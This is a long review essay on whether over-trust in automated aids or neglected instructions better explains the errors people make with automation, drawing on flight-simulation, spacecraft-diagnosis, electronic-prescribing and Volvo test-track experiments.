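# Do complacency and over-trust explain automation-induced errors in driving and health informatics?

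## Over-trust and neglected instructions: the two explanations

Automation-induced errors are mistakes people make because they are working with an automated aid. They miss a problem that the aid missed, or follow the aid when it is wrong. Much of the early research concerned pilots. The same errors occur with partial driving automation, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates but the driver must supervise throughout, and with clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, prompts or recommendations about a patient. The usual explanation is that people come to trust a reliable aid too much and stop checking it. A competing explanation is that they did not follow instructions or warnings that would have prevented the error.

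In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic, to a patient who already takes simvastatin for cholesterol. Together the two drugs can cause severe muscle damage. The prescribing software normally shows an alert for dangerous pairs, but its database lacks this one, so no alert appears and the doctor signs the order. This is an omission error because she missed a problem when the aid failed to flag it. In another case, the software shows an alert for an interaction that does not exist, and she cancels a drug the patient needs, although the drug reference on her desk lists no such interaction. She has made a commission error by following the aid's wrong advice when correct information was available.

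Trust is her expectation that the software will perform well. It becomes over-trust when it exceeds what the software's performance warrants. Reliance is her behaviour, either leaving the search for interactions to the software or following its output. Over-reliance is doing either when she should not. Verification means checking the output against an independent source, here the drug reference. Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events, such as one harmful drug pair among hundreds of harmless orders. It tends to decline with time on task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

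People sometimes rely heavily on systems they do not much trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour and note that people may rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a clearer example, a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them did not think that risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which scores defendants on their likely future behaviour, were particularly reliable. They preferred to use the tools anyway because this lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision.

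Automation bias is the tendency to use an aid's output, or the absence of an alert, in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less often than some standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. Complacency is harder to establish because someone has to choose the standard. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, use manual work as the standard, so operators are complacent if they detect fewer malfunctions with automation than under manual control. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets its standard by modeling a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculating how operators should divide their monitoring to keep its cost down. In the model, the best strategy was the same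 however reliable the automation was, and in earlier experimental data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation showed the more "expensive" monitoring. Under this kind of standard, the doctor who misses one interaction may have checked as often as was sensible and been unlucky.

### The over-trust explanation

The aid is usually right, so the user comes to trust it more and check it less. When the aid eventually fails, she misses the failure because she is no longer checking. On this account, the aid's good record contributes to the error, and users may supervise a more reliable aid less carefully.

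Many researchers and investigators hold some version of the over-trust explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe over-trust as a widely recognised primary cause of automation bias in ergonomics, legal studies and medicine. Parasuraman and Manzey describe both complacency and bias as responses "induced by overtrust", although their own model gives a large role to how people divide their attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board named "automation complacency" as a factor in the fatal collision of an Uber test car in 2018, and the website Visual Expert quotes the line "we are notoriously poor monitors" from the board's report. In medicine, *Black Box Warning* extends the argument to language models that advise on infectious diseases, and predicts that clinicians will overlook fabricated statements because people tend to defer to automated aids.

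The *International AI Safety Report* is a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, with advisory panel members who were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They say that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that users may follow incorrect advice because they overlook signs of an error or regard the system as superior to their own judgement. They also call the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of the bias. They do not list disobeyed instructions among the causes.

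Only one of those causes is trust, which is a weakness in the usual explanation. Users can also check less for reasons that have little to do with what they believe about the aid. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The last two conditions concern workload and tiredness. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* likewise lists trust and confidence in the system alongside high workload, complex tasks and lack of time.

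Jovchevski and colleagues call the alternative the cognitive-heuristic account and trace it to work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. On this account, people try to save mental effort, and following an automated cue takes less effort than searching for information. In a 2000 study, Skitka and her colleagues found that people who believed computers were better decision-makers made more commission errors, but they judged the relationship fairly weak. In their earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance with advice that contradicted the available information. They attributed the difference to how easy the information was to reach. All the relevant data in the earlier study were readily available, so participants needed little vigilance. When information is harder to obtain, they argued, effort and attention matter far more than beliefs about the computer.

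Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The attitude result supports the over-trust explanation, although a favourable attitude to AI in general is not quite the same as trust in the aid being used. The effort result can be explained without trust. Experimenters who find that people check less when they have an aid therefore need a further measurement to show that trust was the reason.

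### The instruction explanation

Someone defending the software in the invented case would ask other questions about the doctor: what the hospital had told her to do, what was on the screen, and whether the software was meant for this patient. Each question corresponds to a different charge, but people tend to group all three under "user error" or "misuse".

One charge is that she broke standing instructions, which are rules given before use. The hospital's induction material may have required prescribers to check every new drug against the reference, or the manual may have stated that the database is incomplete. Similarly, a car's manual states that the system cannot detect certain objects and that the driver must watch the road.

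A different charge is that she ignored a live warning, an alert shown while she was using the system. In this version, the software showed the interaction and she clicked the alert away. Unlike in the original example, the aid worked, and the error occurred because she did not follow the alert.

The remaining accusation is that the user relied on the aid outside its intended purpose. For example, she might use software for a child when it was designed for adults, or engage a motorway driving system on a street with crossing traffic. She may be attentive and have dismissed no warnings, yet still rely on the aid where nobody claimed it worked. If she did not know the aid's limits, whether the accusation is fair depends on how clearly someone explained them to her.

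According to the neglected-instructions explanation, the user received a rule or warning and could have followed it but did not, so the failure it was meant to catch went through. This explanation appears to have no developed scholarly account comparable to the literature on over-trust. It comes mainly from manufacturers, who point to the duties that drivers and other users accept, and from incident reports classified as user error.

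The closest scholarly parallel to the manufacturers' position is probably an argument about blame. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that a person in a high-stakes job who follows an aid without consulting readily accessible evidence may be negligent, which they describe as a "culpable failure to exercise the level of care that a situation reasonably demands". Both positions assume a standard that the user could have met, but Jovchevski and colleagues base it on the duties of the person's role rather than on a manual. They also set limits that a manufacturer might not welcome. Someone with the right expertise must have been able to recognise the contrary evidence with proper effort, and if design or workload made that evidence unreasonably hard to reach, they do not count the error as automation bias.

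### Why both can be true

Over-trust is a psychological cause, while "she did not follow the instructions" describes conduct and compares it with a rule. Both can apply to the same act, and a person may well break the rule because she over-trusts the aid. If she is sure the software would have shown an alert, the instruction to open the drug reference seems a waste of time. Over-trust then leads to the error by causing her to skip the check, so establishing that she broke the rule doesn't explain why she broke it.

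According to The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024), Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo Cars, said that a manual can state very clearly, with pictures, which objects the car cannot see, and yet for some people on the road "it seems like they can't help trusting the car". If he is right, it is accurate to say that these drivers neglected the manual, but that explains very little about why they did.

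The instruction explanation is a real rival only if it makes the stronger claim that the error would not have occurred had the user followed the rule, whatever she felt about the aid. Experiments can test this claim, but it also assumes that people are able to comply. Clinicians can look up each new drug on a quiet ward, but perhaps not on a busy one. It is more doubtful that anyone can pay attention at all times. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues from theories of attention and experimental findings that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans, not merely difficult. Everyone will eventually break a rule that demands it, and those who cause an accident will differ from the rest mainly in when their attention lapsed.

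### Weak and strong automation bias

The effect of a rule about checking depends on what people do with the evidence they find. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, the user follows the aid, or relies on its silence, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the user is aware of the contrary evidence and sets it aside. The doctor who never opened the drug reference shows the weak kind. She would show the strong kind if she had opened it, read that the combination was dangerous, and signed anyway because she was sure the software would have shown an alert.

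Their example of weak bias is a simulated prescribing experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues' *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). Participants made commission errors partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the wrong advice. An instruction to check that information should correct much of this, if people obey it. It would not obviously help with strong bias, where the person has already looked.

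Jovchevski and colleagues base their case for strong bias on two experiments. In one, by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times. The other 38 times, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the expert replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

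The other experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), used a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's earlier choices. Among players whose own judgment was that the stranger was very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged cooperation. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

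The pathologists' errors could reflect ordinary deference. If they were unsure of themselves and had found the AI to be good, it was reasonable to defer to it, even if doing so sometimes led to a wrong answer. Jovchevski and colleagues respond that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the user is in her own judgement. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but still defers to it about a gig worker. This example illustrates bias well, but it is hypothetical. The pathology experiment provides stronger evidence against the deference explanation, because experts who switched to the AI's answer went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. However, the experts could not have known that ratio while they were deciding, and Rosbach and colleagues did not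 control for their confidence.

Parasuraman and Manzey pointed out in 2010 that someone who sees the correct information and still follows the aid may have given that information too little weight, or may have looked at it without taking it in. They found little evidence to decide between these explanations. We therefore can't be sure that a driver who had her eyes on an obstacle, or a doctor who had the reference open, showed strong bias unless we know what she understood.

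### What would tell the explanations apart

If over-trust causes the errors, people who trust the aid more should miss more of its failures and follow more of its bad advice. To test this, investigators have to measure trust independently of the error, and preferably before it. A driver who says after a crash that she trusted the car may be reporting her state of mind or making an excuse. An investigator who infers over-trust from the crash itself has no separate evidence for it. Jovchevski and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning, since they judge whether trust was excessive partly by whether the resulting decisions were correct.

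If over-trust causes the errors, they should also fall after users experience a failure, since a visible failure should lower trust. Such a fall would be useful evidence but not decisive, because a failure may also send people back to the manual, which would reduce errors caused by neglected instructions. Knowing about failures also doesn't always lower trust. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), participants trusted an aid more after learning why it might err, even though they had been told that it had made twice as many errors as they had.

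Over-trust should produce commission errors as well as omissions. Someone who trusts the aid over her own judgment will follow its wrong advice even with correct information in front of her. A person who is merely tired or inattentive should be more prone to miss things. The errors people make when advice is wrong and when it is missing may therefore have different causes. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested this possibility in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* by comparing the two kinds of failure when each first occurred after a run of correct performance.

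If neglected instructions explain the errors, the errors should cluster among users who broke the rules and nearly vanish among those who followed them. A finding that rule-breakers err more is only weak support, because over-trust could have caused both the breach and the error. The better test is how often users err when they look where the rule told them to look, or keep the aid within its stated limits. If they still make many errors, neglected instructions cannot be the main cause. If they make almost none, compliance is enough, and what the other users were thinking matters less for prevention. The pathologists are an early hint that errors persist despite compliance, because the experiment had them form their own judgement first, which is about as much verification as any instruction could require. The seven per cent rate covers all 560 estimates, including those where the advice was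 good, so the rate when the advice was bad must have been higher.

Compliance, like trust, has to be measured independently of the error. Records can show whether a doctor opened the drug reference, but whether she "exercised due care" is a judgement that people tend to make after they know the outcome. Incident counts have the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They counted a case as over-reliance if people relied on an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". That definition covers users who trusted the system, users who were in a hurry and users who ignored instructions, without distinguishing between them.

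A correct alert that the user ignores is the clearest evidence for the neglected-instructions explanation. It also counts against over-trust, because a person who trusted the system too much would have believed the alert. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning, for example, is relying on her software too little. Some cases are more complicated, mostly in cars. A driver may ignore the signal to watch the road because the steering has always coped, so she over-trusts one function of the car and under-trusts another. To classify such a case, one has to know whether the alert warned of the hazard itself or reminded the user to keep checking an aid that seemed to be working well.

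## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and on following wrong advice

In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the aid fails and what to tell participants about it beforehand, and they can sometimes record what participants look at before they act. They can therefore measure trust and compliance separately from the error, although few of the experiments measure both.

### Monitoring one automated task among several

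Much of the later work on complacency starts from an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*. Twenty-four people did three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to hold a marker on a target, switched pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automated routine that checked the engine gauges for malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to notice it and respond.

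For some participants, the routine had constant reliability, catching the same percentage of malfunctions throughout. For the others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with about 82% for those with variable reliability. The difference emerged after roughly 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of complacency, arguing that people stop looking at the gauges when the routine behaves the same way for long enough, but keep looking when its performance changes.

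The experimenters also ran a version in which monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then detected the routine's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or variable.

An ordinary vigilance decrement typically appears when someone has a single monotonous thing to watch, such as a radar screen. But in this experiment, the people who only had to watch the gauges did well. Those with three tasks all worked for the same length of time, yet detection was much worse when reliability was constant. Boredom and the passage of time can't explain that by themselves, so competition between the tasks must be part of the explanation.

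The single-task result also counts against the simplest version of the over-trust explanation. Those participants had as much reason to trust the routine as the others did, but they still caught its failures. If trust reduced detection, it did so only when people had other tasks.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, describes a 20-item questionnaire by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman meant to measure the disposition to complacency. It asks about people's confidence in everyday automation such as cash machines. Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 undergraduates in 2001 and had them perform a similar set of three tasks. High scorers were worse at monitoring the automated system, as the over-trust explanation predicts, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand and which trust in automation should not affect. Scores on the questionnaire correlated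 strongly (0.71) with scores on another about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and fairly strongly (0.60) with proneness to boredom. The complacency questionnaire may therefore identify absent-minded people as well as trusting ones.

### Following an aid that people know to be fallible

In *Automation*, the final report of a NASA-funded project on which Kathleen Mosier collaborated, Skitka describes an experiment that tested whether people would miss the same events without an automated aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

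Skitka told the students with the aid that it might miss an event or give a wrong instruction, while all their other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or about 3%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The students had been trained on the correct responses and had used them successfully in other trials.

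The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But it didn't seem to free up effort for other work, since students with the aid were no better at tracking and rated the session as equally difficult.

Skitka concluded that the missed events were specific to working with an aid and did not reflect a general tendency to lapse. The comparison rules out that these six events were hard to see. It is less decisive about vigilance, because the aid also changed how often the students had to find events themselves. They had to detect all 100 events without the aid, but only the six it did not announce with it, spread over more than an hour. People tend to miss rare signals, so some of the difference could come from that rarity rather than from any belief about the aid.

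At the end of the session, the students estimated that the aid had notified them of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They gave a similar estimate for the accuracy of its directives, whose actual accuracy was also 94%. All of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. The students therefore trusted the aid less than its performance warranted, but still relied on it heavily. Over-trust could still explain their errors, because estimates given after the session may reflect failures they had noticed by then rather than what they assumed at the moment of each error. However, that would leave no measurement supporting the over-trust explanation.

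The correlations within the group give it a little more support. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. So did students who felt it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, and this feeling correlated most strongly with commission errors (0.66). Skitka's results on perceived reliability are unusable because her table and text conflict. The negative correlations in the table imply that people who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but she writes in the text that those who considered it most reliable made the fewest.

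Further studies in the project tested whether people follow wrong directives because they never look at the gauges or because they look but give them too little weight. Skitka gave participants written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. When they had both sources, participants showed no systematic preference for the computer. In the aeroplane scenario, they followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka inferred that people in the flight simulation had not looked at the gauges, and that they would have used the contrary information if they had seen it.

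The scenarios also revealed a cause of error that neither explanation covers. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, people often preferred to act. In the nuclear scenario, they were especially inclined to shut down the reactor when doing nothing might release radioactivity, regardless of how reliable the source recommending the shutdown was. Aids usually recommend some action, so some apparent deference to a computer may be a preference for acting.

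### Telling people to check

If people make these errors because they neglect instructions, a clear instruction and a reminder should reduce them. Another experiment in Skitka's project tested this with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. All of them were told that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group was also told that they must verify, and was taught about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

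| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about the errors and told to verify | 2.59 |

Ordering people to verify made no significant difference compared with the optional wording, and neither did the on-screen reminder or a second crew member. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third. None of these measures reduced omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

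Unsurprisingly, an order to verify directives left omissions unchanged, since an aid that misses an event gives no directive to verify. Skitka gave the students who learned about the errors a more suitable instruction, which was to monitor the system even when the aid gave no directive, but they missed as many events as anyone else.

This is evidence against using instructions as a remedy, but it doesn't refute the stronger claim from the previous section that the errors would not have occurred if people had followed the rule. Skitka counted responses but did not record where people looked, so the students may have neglected the instruction to verify, or they may have looked at the gauges and followed the aid anyway.

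In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people check, or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as responsible. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been present, which is a reason to be wary of people's later accounts of what they saw.

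### When skipping a check is sensible

All these studies count missed failures or wrong actions. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that such counts cannot establish complacency. Someone monitoring several things cannot watch them all continuously, so she will miss some events even if she divides her attention optimally. They argued that to establish complacency, researchers must show that she checked less often than the optimal rate.

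The optimal rate depends on what a check costs and what it might save. Let *p* be the probability that the aid has failed on a given occasion, *L* the cost of missing the failure and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always reveals a failure, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the aid fails once in 200 uses. If missing a failure is 50 times as bad as having to make a check, the expected loss from not checking is 50/200, or 0.25 of a check, so it is rational to skip the check. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the expected loss is equal to 5 checks, and it is rational to check. The two options are equal when a miss is 200 times as bad as a check.

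Over 1,000 uses, the aid would fail about five times. At a loss of 50 per miss and 1 per check, someone who never checks would miss every failure and lose about 250, while someone who always checks would lose 1,000. An experimenter who counted only misses would call the person who never checks complacent, although her policy loses less.

Applying this to the experiments requires a value for *L*, and nobody knows how much missing a gauge mattered to a student taking part for course credit. Roughly 6 in 100 of the directives in Skitka's study were wrong, so checking one was worthwhile if following a wrong directive was more than about 17 times as bad for the participant as the effort of glancing at the gauge. That would obviously be true for a pilot, but for a student it might depend on how much she cared about the experimenter's request to be accurate.

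*A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* addresses this objection by calculating an optimum for monitoring, with mixed results. Participants for whom monitoring was more demanding became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should produce the opposite pattern, since trust has more time to build as the session goes on.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, raised the more basic objection that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover. They proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

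The objection is strongest when the miss itself is the only evidence of complacency, because complacency could then explain any miss. It is weaker against a study that first defines a standard of checking and then records whether people met it.

### People who checked everything and still went wrong

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin ran studies of that sort. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could test it by clicking to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters had worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they could compare these with the readings each participant opened.

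This only partly answers Moray and Inagaki. The measure defines the necessary readings as those that establish whether the diagnosis is right, without considering whether checking was worth the effort. But the experimenters had also told participants to check the diagnoses. The measure is therefore a good record of how far participants followed a standing instruction, which is the evidence required for the instruction explanation.

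In early experiments by Bahner and colleagues (2008), between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that these participants tended not to verify the aid's diagnoses properly, and that only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to check too little. So far the results fit both complacency and over-trust fairly well, since people skipped checks that would have exposed the error, perhaps because they had come to trust the aid.

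The next results fit these explanations less well. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students on the simulation and gave 42 of them one of three versions of the aid. The simplest version only diagnosed faults, another also listed the steps needed to repair them, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told these 42 students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

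Eighteen of the 42 participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between versions of the aid. The fault was not especially difficult, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Most participants had done more or less what the experimenters asked, opening about 93% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly, with no decline over time. They stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues describe as learning to check economically.

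Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to expose it. Those who made the error and those who avoided it did not differ significantly in how much of the necessary information they opened. But those who avoided it slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who made it went through the contradictory readings at the same speed as the normal ones. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the people who made the error kept opening the readings as instructed but no longer paid attention to them.

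If neglected instructions are the main cause of errors, errors should nearly vanish among people who follow the rule, as proposed in the previous section. Here they did not. These participants broke the instruction only if it required them to take in what the readings showed as well as open them, and an observer cannot tell whether someone has done that. The same difficulty arises with drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road. In prescribing experiments, by contrast, some errors occurred because participants did not open the available information.

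In *Misuse of automation*, a follow-up with 88 engineering students, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey told all participants always to cross-check the aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the eleven people who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had looked at, including three who said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following it.

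That one participant is the only clear case of strong automation bias among the eleven. But the numbers are very small, and people answered the questions after committing to a diagnosis. They may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it as normal because that fitted their decision, as Mosier's pilots remembered cues that were not there. However, only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling their readings.

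Participants checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort, even though the instruction stayed the same. In the earlier experiment, they completed almost 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and about 91% for the most complex. The drop was largest among those with the most automated aid. To tell two similar faults apart, these participants had to intervene in the system and watch what happened, a step they tended to omit. They also never had to carry out repairs by hand, and Manzey and colleagues think the habit of leaving actions to the aid carried over into checking it. If so, the design of the aid affected how well people followed the instruction to check it.

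Experts can also follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with in-flight icing. Decision aids improved the pilots' responses when the information was accurate. With inaccurate information, the pilots did worse than they had with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that it was wrong. Their performance declined more with an aid that recommended a response than with one that only reported the icing condition.

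### What a failure does to trust and to checking

Reichenbach and colleagues also asked participants directly about their trust in the aid and varied their experience of it. Half the participants saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Some then worked through 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others worked through 20.

Only 2 of the 44 people who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure, and participants who had seen it opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. This is about the best evidence for the over-trust explanation among these experiments, because trust, checking and errors all changed in the direction it predicts.

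The timing fits the over-trust explanation less well. Trust recovered slowly after the failure, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but people did not check less as it recovered. If over-trust caused the errors, then among people who had seen no early failure, those with a longer run of correct diagnoses should have trusted the aid most and been the most likely to err. Instead, 3 of 22 erred after 20 correct diagnoses and 6 of 22 after five. The difference was not significant, so it does not show that a long run protects people, but there is no sign of the predicted increase.

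Besides lowering trust, the early failure may have made the warning to cross-check believable, or shown people what a contradiction looks like on the display. Reichenbach and colleagues did not separate these possible effects.

Failures do not always have this effect. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand over a simple categorisation task to an automated system. The proportion of students who used it did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the failure period. Riley measured whether people used the automation, not whether they checked it, and someone may have good reasons to keep using a faulty aid while watching it more closely.

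### The attention model

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey brought the monitoring and advice experiments into a single model centred on attention.

The process begins with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to be less attentive with a particular system. This readiness is greater when the system is reliable, consistent or highly automated, and it also depends on the person's personality and attitudes to technology. Trust affects the process mostly at this stage.

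Whether that readiness affects behaviour depends on the situation. A person with nothing else to do may monitor the system well. If she has other tasks or is tired, her attention shifts away from the automated task. She may then look at the underlying information less often, or keep looking at it but process it less thoroughly.

Over-trusting an aid has no visible consequence as long as the aid is right. If the aid misses a problem, the user misses it too and makes an omission error. If it gives wrong advice, the user follows it and makes a commission error. In the model, both errors have the same cause, and the type of error depends on how the aid fails.

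Each time an operator pays less attention and nothing goes wrong, she learns that less attention is safe, so her complacency potential rises. It falls again when she notices a failure.

The model accounts for several results that are hard to explain by simple over-trust. People in the single-task version of the 1993 experiment detected failures well because no other task competed for their attention. Skitka's students could underestimate the aid and still leave the work to it. Manzey's participants could open every reading and still fail to take one of them in.

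A model with this many influences can accommodate almost any result, so Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about falsification partly applies to it. Its feedback loop does make a testable prediction, that attention should decline over a long run of success, but the Berlin experiments support this only weakly. Participants looked at fewer optional readings but continued to open the necessary ones. In Skitka's experiment, any attention the aid freed did not improve tracking. Manzey and colleagues did find that people with the most automated aid became better at remembering a secondary task, which is closer to what we would expect if attention moves between tasks.

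Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it occurs in experts as well as beginners. No instruction eliminated the errors in the experiments here, which is consistent with that conclusion, but some training and instruction reduced them. Teaching students about the errors cut commission errors by a third in Skitka's experiment, and a single experience of failure reduced them much further in Berlin. A plain order to check achieved the least. Manzey's participants followed such an order most of the time, but every group with an aid received it, so the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

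### The case against "non-compliance"

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) challenges the instruction explanation more than the over-trust one. Hollnagel and Dekker criticize the habit of treating people as unreliable components that training and procedures can bring into line, though they do not discuss complacency by name. They distinguish work as imagined by the people who write procedures from work as done. The two always differ, and workers make systems function by adapting to the difference. Investigators frequently explain accidents by non-compliance, yet Hollnagel and Dekker cite evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it, particularly in unusual situations.

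Their clearest case is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes after software pushed its nose down. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training to fly it. Neither pilots nor airlines knew that the software existed, so no rule about checking could have helped the crews.

This argument rests on cases and earlier research, and the laboratory experiments do not directly support it. Skitka's gauges were always right, and the Berlin group had worked out which readings would expose each wrong diagnosis. Participants could therefore follow the instruction, and doing so had no drawback except perhaps the time it took. These conditions favour the instruction explanation, because workplaces seldom offer a check that is infallible and takes only a mouse click. Even so, some people in Berlin made every necessary check and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

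## Drivers who were warned, instructed and watching the road

A driver who watches the road, sees an obstacle and does not steer around it makes much the same mistake as the Berlin participants. Researchers in Sweden, several of them from Volvo Cars, created this situation on a test track after telling drivers about the car's limits and reminding them to pay attention.

### The obstacle on the test track

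Trent Victor and colleagues published the experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later used the videos of 76 of the drivers to time each one's actions, and reported the results in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h, and did not have to steer or brake. The experimenters simulated the automation with the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person plays the part of the machine. The drive went smoothly for 30 minutes.

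Sixteen participants received written instructions, and the other 60 received more detailed classroom training. The experimenters told all of them to supervise the car continuously and intervene whenever necessary. They explained that the car had limits and gave examples of situations it could not handle, including objects in the lane.

During the drive, a test leader in the back seat also watched the driver's eyes and triggered a reminder to look at the road after long or repeated glances away. If the driver ignored it, stronger reminders followed, which added cues such as a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

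At the end of the drive, a garbage bag or an inflatable car lay in the lane. Drivers could first see it from a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The lead car then hid it until suddenly changing lanes about three seconds before impact. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help, since 9 of the 30 with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

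Afterwards, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Forty-six reported high trust, 26 reported low trust and four were in between. All 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group. About 95% of them said they had expected the car to act, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. Victor and colleagues called this an expectation mismatch, meaning that the drivers expected the car to deal with the object, but it did not.

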